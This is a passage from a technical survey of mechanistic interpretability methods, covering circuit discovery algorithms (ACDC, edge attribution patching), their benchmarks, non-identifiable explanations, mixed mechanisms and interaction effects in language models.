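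*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task. So even in arithmetic, a researcher who knows one solution still has to check whether a new network uses it.

### Computations with no short description

Factual recall may lack the kind of compact algorithm that researchers found for modular addition. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and other researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport a well-known athlete plays. They traced the recall to the early MLP layers, which process the athlete's name and make the sport available to later layers. But they could not explain how the neurons in those layers get the sport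 from the name.

The model may not use a neat set of steps to recall an athlete's sport. Most athletes' names don't imply a sport, so the model has to store each pairing of athlete and sport. If it spreads each pairing over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many pairings, then no neuron has a role that a researcher could describe in a sentence. A hypothesis about what each neuron does might be little more than a copy of the weights. Redwood Research raised the possibility that much of what large models compute is "irreducibly complex", with no version that people would understand.

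How hard it is to write down a hypothesis depends on the level of description. "The early MLP layers look up the sport" can be tested by patching, and it helps anyone who wants to know where the model stores such facts. It doesn't predict which athletes the model will get wrong, or what else would change if somebody edited the neurons in those layers.

### Explanations that cover only some inputs

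Researchers sometimes describe a component's role in a way that fits all their prompts but fails on slightly different ones. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this problem in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, where they tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

To answer a multiple-choice question with options labelled A to D, a model has to identify the right option and produce its letter. Researchers studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right option to the letter, a skill that a smaller version seems to lack. The version with 7 billion parameters got 32 per cent of questions right when scored on the text of the options, but only 26 per cent, about chance, when scored on the letters. The 70-billion version got 65 per cent right on the text and 68 per cent on the letters.

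Among Chinchilla's more than 5,000 attention heads and MLP blocks, the researchers found 45 that accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. When they patched in the activations of all 45 from another question, they recovered almost all of the model's performance. Several of the heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output, so the researchers named them "correct letter" heads.

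Explaining how these heads find the right letter was harder. The researchers hypothesized that they use a feature meaning "nth item in a list". Results on ordinary questions were promising, because the researchers could reduce the information the heads use to a few dimensions without losing performance. But in ordinary questions the third option is always C, so a feature for "third item" and a feature for "the letter C" would behave alike. When the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, the hypothesis explained only part of what the heads did.

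The Chinchilla results show that patching can find the important components of a large model, at least near the output. Working out what those components compute, the other part of a hypothesis, required new prompts that broke the usual link between position and letter, and even then the researchers found only part of the answer. Khadka's later tests on multiple-choice questions and capital cities used GPT-2 small, so they don't show what the components of a much larger model represent.

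### When thousands of hypotheses fit

Good hypotheses can be scarce, but Méloux and colleagues showed that there can also be far too many. They trained tiny networks on logic functions and listed every explanation that passed the field's usual tests.

Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A person can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, including these two:

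- A or B is true, and A and B are not both true.
- A is true and B is false, or B is true and A is false.

Both recipes always give the right answer, but they produce different intermediate results. If both inputs are false, for example, the first recipe has one true intermediate result ("not both true") and the second has none. A researcher who asks how the network computes XOR wants to know which recipe it follows, if either.

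The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers approached it from both directions:

| Approach | What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | Subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves | 85 |
| | Ways to assign logic steps to the neurons of each one | About 536 on average, or 45,543 in all |
| Algorithm first | Places in the network where either of two chosen algorithms passes every interchange test | 159, with some for each algorithm |

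Each of these explanations gets a perfect score by its own standard, and most are incompatible with each other. Preferring the simplest doesn't identify a single explanation, because several are equally simple. The second approach also tested only two algorithms, out of the 56 ways to build XOR that the researchers had listed for a network of this depth.

The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output.

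Méloux and colleagues studied networks far simpler than language models, and they accept that the problem might not carry over. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should explain why. Language models do have several circuits for some behaviours, though nobody can list every explanation of such a behaviour the way the researchers did for XOR.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results, and nobody needs to choose between them. Someone who only wants to control a model on familiar inputs may not need to choose either. Someone who wants to predict what a model will do in a new situation has more reason to choose, because explanations that fit every tested input equally well may make different predictions there.

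### Maps that can fit anything

Part of the problem lies in the map between the algorithm and the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that it can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof makes five assumptions:

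- The possible inputs are countable, as text is.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result is possible because of the second assumption, that the activations always identify the input. Under this assumption, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and produce activations that lead to that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they admit that the second and third can fail.

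The experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that could not do the task. They tested a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects on models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible, non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly. It also fitted trained models that were too small to have learned the task, though less well.

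Despite the perfect scores, the map's accuracy was low when the researchers trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and a map that has memorized its examples would count. Testing on new names or new kinds of prompt is therefore one way to detect such a map.

Another response is to restrict the map, usually to linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not carry out elaborate calculations on them. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy tracked the model's performance on the task. This suggests that a linear map reveals something about the network. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, so some of their accuracy may come from the maps rather than the network.

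The restriction to linear maps is safe only if models represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends it on the evidence so far. The paper acknowledges that small networks trained to repeat sequences can use non-linear representations, but reports no known case, as of August 2025, of a pretrained large language model representing a variable with a causal role non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues read the evidence differently, citing several studies that point to non-linear representation in neural networks. They recommend linear maps where researchers have a reason to expect linear features. With an unfamiliar behaviour, a researcher has no such reason, so a failed test could mean either that the hypothesised algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple.

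### Living with partial and competing hypotheses

Most real hypotheses are partly right. If 70 per cent of the swaps come out as predicted, the algorithm might be nearly correct, or it might be a misleading account of something else. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) offered an early answer, which was to look for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. This standard is demanding because one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set.

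Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network with different algorithms for different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, as in the example at the start of this section, and tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. The model kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. No single hypothesis was right for the layers in between. The hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers together did better than those for the other pairs, but it was only partly accurate.

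The only hypothesis that scored perfectly at every layer was that the model goes straight from the three numbers to the total. This hypothesis has no intermediate step, so it would be true of any model that gets the sums right. The researchers therefore report each explanation's faithfulness, measured by interchange intervention accuracy, along with its strength, which is the share of inputs for which it includes a real intermediate step. Both figures are needed because a researcher can always increase faithfulness by reducing strength.

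Combining algorithms improved this trade-off. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. The advantage disappeared when the researchers accepted 80 per cent faithfulness, because single algorithms and combinations then both covered every input.

This is a more honest way to report a partial explanation, but it doesn't explain why the model would treat some inputs differently from others. The method assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeed, so it shows only where each algorithm works. The researchers also chose tasks for which they could write down the likely algorithms themselves.

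A third reply is to compare each explanation with explicit alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from Méloux's group, takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

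The basic remedy is to run the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism, such as a copy with random weights. If the explanation fits the copy about as well, its fit to the original is little evidence that it is correct. Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and some comparisons require only shuffled labels or a random rotation of the activations.

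A comparison with random networks does not help when several explanations fit the trained network and none fits the random ones. The paper recommends that researchers then report every explanation that still fits, instead of picking one, and look for new interventions that would tell them apart. In the addition example, they would report that an output of 12 fits two hypotheses and choose another pair of inputs. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

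The proposal also assumes that researchers have candidate hypotheses to compare. It explicitly excludes exploratory work, in which they are still trying to come up with one.

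## Can automatic search replace the hypothesis?

Automatic circuit discovery can do part of the work without a hypothesis about what each connection in a model computes. It tests the connections and keeps those that matter for a behaviour, and it has replaced much of the manual patching used to find the early circuits. But researchers still have to decide what to search for, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how to interpret the circuits it finds.

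### Pruning connections one by one

Once researchers have chosen a behaviour, a score and a unit of analysis, they patch activations until they have removed everything the behaviour doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which takes a set of prompts, a matching set of counterfactual prompts and a threshold, τ.

1. ACDC starts with every connection in the model as its current circuit.
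2. It goes to the output and picks one connection leading into it. It replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from the counterfactual prompt.
3. It measures how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they move apart.
4. If the cut raises the divergence by less than τ, ACDC removes the connection for good. Otherwise it puts the connection back.
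5. It does the same for the other connections into that part, then works backwards through the model to the input.

If the current divergence is 0.050 and τ is 0.010, ACDC drops a connection whose removal raises the divergence to 0.054 and keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.080.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests connections. Suppose two connections carry the same information and either is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still carries the information, and then keeps the second, which now looks essential. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the other one. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed their results.

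ACDC found all five types of component in the greater-than circuit, but it was sensitive to its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced them with zeros. On the docstring task it did well with a score designed for that task, while on the indirect object task the logit difference gave worse results than the KL divergence. The researchers could tell good settings from bad ones because they already knew the correct circuits, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar behaviour.

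### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC runs the model once for every connection it tests. That is feasible for GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections, but a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million. Attribution patching instead estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how quickly the score would change if an activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every activation.

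Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write out the formula for edge attribution patching (EAP), where "edge" is another word for connection:

s(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is the output of an earlier part u on the original prompt, x_u′ is its output on the counterfactual, and L is the score, such as the logit difference. The gradient measures how L responds to changes in the input to the later part v on the original prompt. The product therefore estimates how far the score would fall if a researcher patched only the connection from u to v.

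For example, suppose u outputs (3, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 1) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.4, 0.9). The estimate is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + (1 − 1) × 0.9 = 0.8. The second output value has the larger gradient but contributes nothing because it is the same on both prompts.

Seth and colleagues report that EAP needs one forward and backward pass for all the connections together, while ACDC needs one forward pass for each connection. EAP is less accurate, because its formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of some activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. If the activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching would lower the score by 2. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

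EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) takes the gradient at m points on the way from the counterfactual to the original, and averages them:

s_IG(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂x_v, taken at x_v′ + (k/m)(x_v − x_v′) for k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. That is much closer to the true value of 2, but it takes about five times as much computation. In either version, researchers then build a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, up to a size they choose.

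### How the methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on a common benchmark covering indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, it measured the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. It then calculated the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so a smaller area is better. The table gives some results for GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

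| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

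EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best overall in these 2025 tests. Plain EAP, the layer-by-layer version, and a method that learns which connections to switch off scored nearly as well. The benchmark has a public leaderboard for newer methods.

Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, although it should be more accurate than EAP, which only approximates it. In a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They could run it on only a few examples, and it measures each connection by itself, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

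The ranking also depends on the desired circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task in five Pythia models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits got 88 to 96 per cent of prompts right. EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of connections got 2 to 15 per cent right, and EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections to reach half of the full model's accuracy. One likely reason is that EAP-IG ranks connections independently, so the top-ranked connections may not form a working path.

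### Learning how to search

All of these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka asked whether a program could learn to search and reuse what it learned. In the resulting system, MechRL, a program removes connections from GPT-2 small, in batches or one component at a time, and decides when to stop. It learns by trial and error, receiving a reward for a smaller circuit and a large penalty if faithfulness drops below a target.

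After training on 12 prompt sets, the program found circuits for seven new behaviours with no further training. Faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns and 0.83 for a simple syllogism, and a short spell of extra training raised the second figure to 0.92. The circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named. But the older methods were usually better on size or cost:

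| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: model runs | EAP-IG: connections | MechRL: connections | MechRL: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Indirect objects | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 2,539 |
| Capital cities | 113 (faithfulness 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

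Unless marked otherwise in the table, these circuits have a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The last column excludes about 600,000 model runs for the original training and another 40,000 for the extra training on each new behaviour (agreement and capital cities).

MechRL does more than copy the attribution scores. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the connections it kept would not be in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting them lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. But MechRL still needs EAP-IG to first narrow the 32,000 connections to 3,000 candidates. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidates.

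A learned search can apply some of what it learned on one behaviour to the next. Each new behaviour still needs a score and pairs of prompts. Khadka automated only the search, "not the interpretation of what each component computes".

### What the search takes as given

Seth and colleagues blame the difficulty of constructing pairs of prompts for keeping circuit discovery "largely confined to the canonical task set". Their toolkit uses templates to build pairs from a user's own data, which helps when the data has a regular structure, such as questions with labelled answers. Of its 13 search algorithms, 11 need pairs. The other two use only the original prompts, but somebody still has to collect those prompts and define what counts as doing the task.

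Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the behaviour under study, as it does in manual patching. A search will return a circuit whichever counterfactual researchers choose.

Even with the prompts settled, researchers have to decide how to ablate whatever lies outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* broke this decision into six choices in 2024:

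- the size of the units
- whether to ablate components, single connections or longer branches
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or the value on another prompt
- whether to edit every token position or only some
- whether to remove a signal from the original run or restore it to the counterfactual run
- whether to edit the circuit or everything else

Each of the earlier studies it compared differed from all the others in at least one of these choices, which can affect the ranking of search methods as well as the scores of individual circuits. EAP scored 0.03 on Mueller and colleagues' measure (lower is better) for indirect objects in GPT-2 when it searched with counterfactual activations, and 0.28 with averages. The benchmark ablates with counterfactual activations, so a search that does the same has an advantage. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation can reverse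 a ranking.

Automatic search produces a list of connections, but people still need a hypothesis about what those connections carry. The second half of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests how well methods find where a model represents an intermediate result, and people have to specify that result. For two-digit addition, they proposed that models carry the one, as children learn to do. The best match that any method found agreed with this algorithm on 66 per cent of swaps in Llama-3.1 and 46 per cent in Gemma-2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The benchmark can't show whether better search would improve those figures or the models add in some other way.

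### One circuit, two mechanisms

Most search methods also assume that the model handles every prompt in the dataset the same way. EAP, for instance, scores each connection on each prompt and then averages the scores. A connection that matters a lot for half the prompts and not at all for the rest can get a high average, and it then goes into the same circuit as connections that matter only for the other half.

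Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks, addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, which requires the model to track which things go together. For example, a prompt states that one box holds medicine and another holds a rose, and the model has to complete a sentence about the contents of the first box. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 with 600 prompts, half from each task, and kept the top 5 per cent of connections. They also found a circuit for each task separately.

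| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, so the tasks probably use different mechanisms. The circuit found on the mixture performs well on both tasks. Of its connections, 28 per cent appear in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. It looks like two circuits added together, and at 5 per cent of a million connections, or about 50,000, it was large enough to contain both. Someone who saw only the combined circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

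The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG. It also held in GPT-2 when the researchers ablated each connection directly, without gradients. With plain EAP it held for seven of nine. One of the two exceptions was addition with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the paper's main example depends on the search method. Rai and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen without the faithfulness score revealing it, not that it always will.

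A single task might also be a mixture, though a less obvious one than addition and boxes. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of people in the sentence, the wording, or whether people were identified by names or letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than scores would vary between samples of test prompts.

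| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), a circuit made for prompts about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box, compared with 0.93 for the circuit made for the eighth. Sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list, had no failures.

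The seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within one task. Three of them come from replacing names with letters in indirect-object prompts, which broke transfer in all three models tested. Other pairs are less clear. One transfer between box positions fell short by 5.9 percentage points, just over the 5.3-point margin for noise. The 86 pairs that transfer in only one direction are harder to interpret, because one variant might use everything the other uses plus something extra.

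Other research on indirect objects casts doubt on the idea that each task has one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two such studies. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the published circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. In 2026, Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt in three models and found that the circuits fall into families by prompt template.

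### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to group the prompts first and then find one circuit per group. Their version of the grouping step uses the attribution scores that EAP-IG already calculates:

1. For each prompt, score every connection.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total, and record only which connections are in it.
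3. Compress each of these long lists of yes and no into 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to put prompts with similar numbers together.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Given a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2, the method made seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. Circuits from one task's groups scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked moderately well on all the prompts.

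Within a task, the method did well on the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. It put between 87 and 100 per cent of prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For four of the seven, the new circuits also divided the prompts cleanly, each working on only one variant. Random splits produced some division of this kind for two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

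Even the successful groups are only candidates for separate mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. The method inherits any errors in the attribution scores. Within tasks, the researchers set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic estimate produced too many. Somebody still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and there may be no simple description of it. A more basic problem is that prompts with different words could produce different scores even if the model processes them the same way, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found something very similar.

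### Many circuits, one mechanism

The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word and ten more random words, after which the first five repeat. The model has to continue with the target, whether the words are rare or common. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

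The circuits looked specialised because those from the same band shared slightly more connections than those from different bands, and because the circuits for rarer words were bigger in the four larger models. From these results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models have separate mechanisms for rare words.

The functional tests supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers took the core of connections found in all five conditions and added the connections unique to one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. Connections found only for rare words helped nearly as much with common words. Connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Swapping internal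 activations between bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

The remaining advantage of about 2 or 3 points for a circuit's own band disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros. That isn't conclusive, because zero ablation left the larger models performing almost at chance.

Much of the variety comes from the search itself. About 90 per cent of the connections unique to one band appeared in only one of the three runs, yet circuits from different runs worked equally well on each other's prompts. This would be expected if the model has several interchangeable routes and ACDC keeps whichever one remains after its sequence of cuts. It also illustrates in practice what proofs and toy examples show, that many explanations can fit one network.

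Scoring circuits by source, the usual method, can hide this by making an incomplete circuit look complete. It keeps all of the chosen components' outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, the core common to all five conditions got 12 per cent of prompts right when scored by connection and about 97 per cent when scored by source.

To check whether these tests could find separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that answering from the table relied on MLP blocks. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped much less, and the connections unique to one rule did not help with the other.

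In a smaller repeat with subject–verb agreement, the researchers also found different circuits that transferred well, but the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently bigger. They studied only one family of models and one kind of variation, and they write, "We do not claim that all structural variation is phantom."

### How both findings can hold

The two studies changed different things. One made a word rarer, which leaves the structure of the prompt unchanged, while the other asked about the eighth box instead of the first, which may call for a different way of finding the answer. Their results agree where the tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues' sequence completion is also a copying task, and all of its circuits transferred in both directions.

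Both studies also rely on whether circuits transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue from circuits that look different but transfer, and Rai and colleagues from circuits that don't transfer. One mechanism can appear as many circuits, and one circuit can contain several mechanisms. Neither study gives much reason to trust appearance alone. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

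Together, the studies weaken the 86 one-way pairs as evidence. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1 per cent of prompts right on more common words, but circuits found on more common words got only 71.7 per cent right on rarer ones. That is a large gap for circuits that otherwise seem to do the same thing. The seven two-way failures are stronger evidence, though the margin for noise covers only the choice of test prompts, not how much a circuit would change if the researchers ran the search again on new prompts.

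A circuit can also transfer well to tasks that use different mechanisms. The circuit from the mixture of addition and boxes transferred well to both tasks because it contained both mechanisms. For copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues had further evidence of a single mechanism, because the common core contained most of the attention heads that perform induction. But they did not look for differences at particular token positions or inside components. According to their account of Franco and colleagues' study, a name mover can carry quite different signals for different templates while doing the same job, and a search over heads and connections would not distinguish these cases.

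Transfer tests also need someone to choose what to vary. Researchers chose word frequency, letters for names and the position of a box by guessing what might change the model's method. They would have to make new guesses for a model that adjusts its answers to suit the user's beliefs, and a circuit that transferred across every variant they tested could still fail on a variant they hadn't thought of.

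## What happens when several parts are edited at once?

Researchers searching for circuits mostly score a model's parts one at a time and then make a claim about the whole group. This works if the effects of separate edits add up. Often they don't, because one part can stand in for another, or two parts can be useless without each other. Editing parts together can expose these relationships, but researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and a model with many edits may no longer work in the way they set out to study.

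### When effects don't add up

Let Δ(A) be the fall in a model's score when a researcher removes part A, and Δ(A,B) the fall when the researcher removes A and B together. The interaction of the two edits is the joint effect minus the separate ones:

I(A,B) = Δ(A,B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

In an invented example, a model scores 5.0, mostly because of A, and B does nothing while A is working. Removing only A lowers the score by just 0.5 because B takes over. Removing only B doesn't change the score, and removing both lowers it by 4.0, so I = 4.0 − 0.5 − 0 = 3.5. Testing A and B separately makes A look unimportant and B irrelevant, even though together they account for four fifths of the score.

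*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names three basic arrangements after logic gates. In an OR arrangement either part alone is enough, in an AND arrangement the model needs both, and in an additive arrangement each part contributes its own share. The table gives idealised numbers for two parts together worth 4 points. The "remove" columns show the fall from a normal run, and the "restore" columns show the rise when a researcher puts the signal back into a counterfactual run.

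| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction (removal) | Restore only A | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Removing one part at a time misses both halves of an OR arrangement, in which either part is enough to produce the behavior. Restoring one part at a time has the same problem with an AND arrangement, in which both parts are needed. A greedy search such as ACDC usually finds one half, but favoring small circuits makes it more likely to drop the other.

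Both patterns occur in the indirect-object circuit. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested every head in GPT-2 small by both restoring and removing it, using the three-name prompts as counterfactuals. Restoring one of the name movers raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. The nine heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads when removed, but eight dropped out of the top 26 when restored, because restoring one head does little while the others still carry the wrong signal.

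Large groups of heads also interact. In the same study, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name once it is ablated. This complicates faithfulness scores, since the effect of ablating everything outside a circuit depends on what remains.

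The size of the problem depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that a part's interaction with the rest of the model can be large only if changing the prompt shifts both far and the score responds non-linearly over that range. For subject–verb agreement, where one word changes from singular to plural, removing heads and restoring them produced almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.996. For indirect objects with three-name prompts, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Very similar prompts keep interactions small, but they can hide parts of the mechanism. When the researchers only swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads made the top 26 when ranked by removal.

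### Too many combinations to test

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2^144 subsets in all. Its roughly 32,000 connections form about 512 million pairs. Testing every pair of heads is feasible, but it is not enough if three or more parts can replace one another.

Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edit from gradients, doesn't avoid this problem. Its estimates are first-order, meaning that they treat the score as a straight line in every direction. The estimate for a joint edit is then just the sum of the separate estimates:

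Δ(A,B) ≈ g_A · d_A + g_B · d_B

Here d is the change the edit makes to a part's activation, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. This estimate gives every pair an interaction of exactly zero. Real interactions first appear in the second-order terms, which describe how the gradient for A changes as B changes.

Suppose the score is 4 × min(1, a + b), where a and b are activations that both equal 1. Their sum is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so a slight change to either activation leaves the score at 4 and both gradients are zero. Setting one activation to zero also leaves the score at 4, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0.

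Better estimates for single parts can't solve this in general. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based on those three measurements can tell them apart. A researcher has to damage the model first and then measure both parts again.

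### Models that make up for missing parts

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in 2022 by ablating the name movers. It was the first well-known case of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. Gong and colleagues later found that removing the name movers reduced the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to the answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

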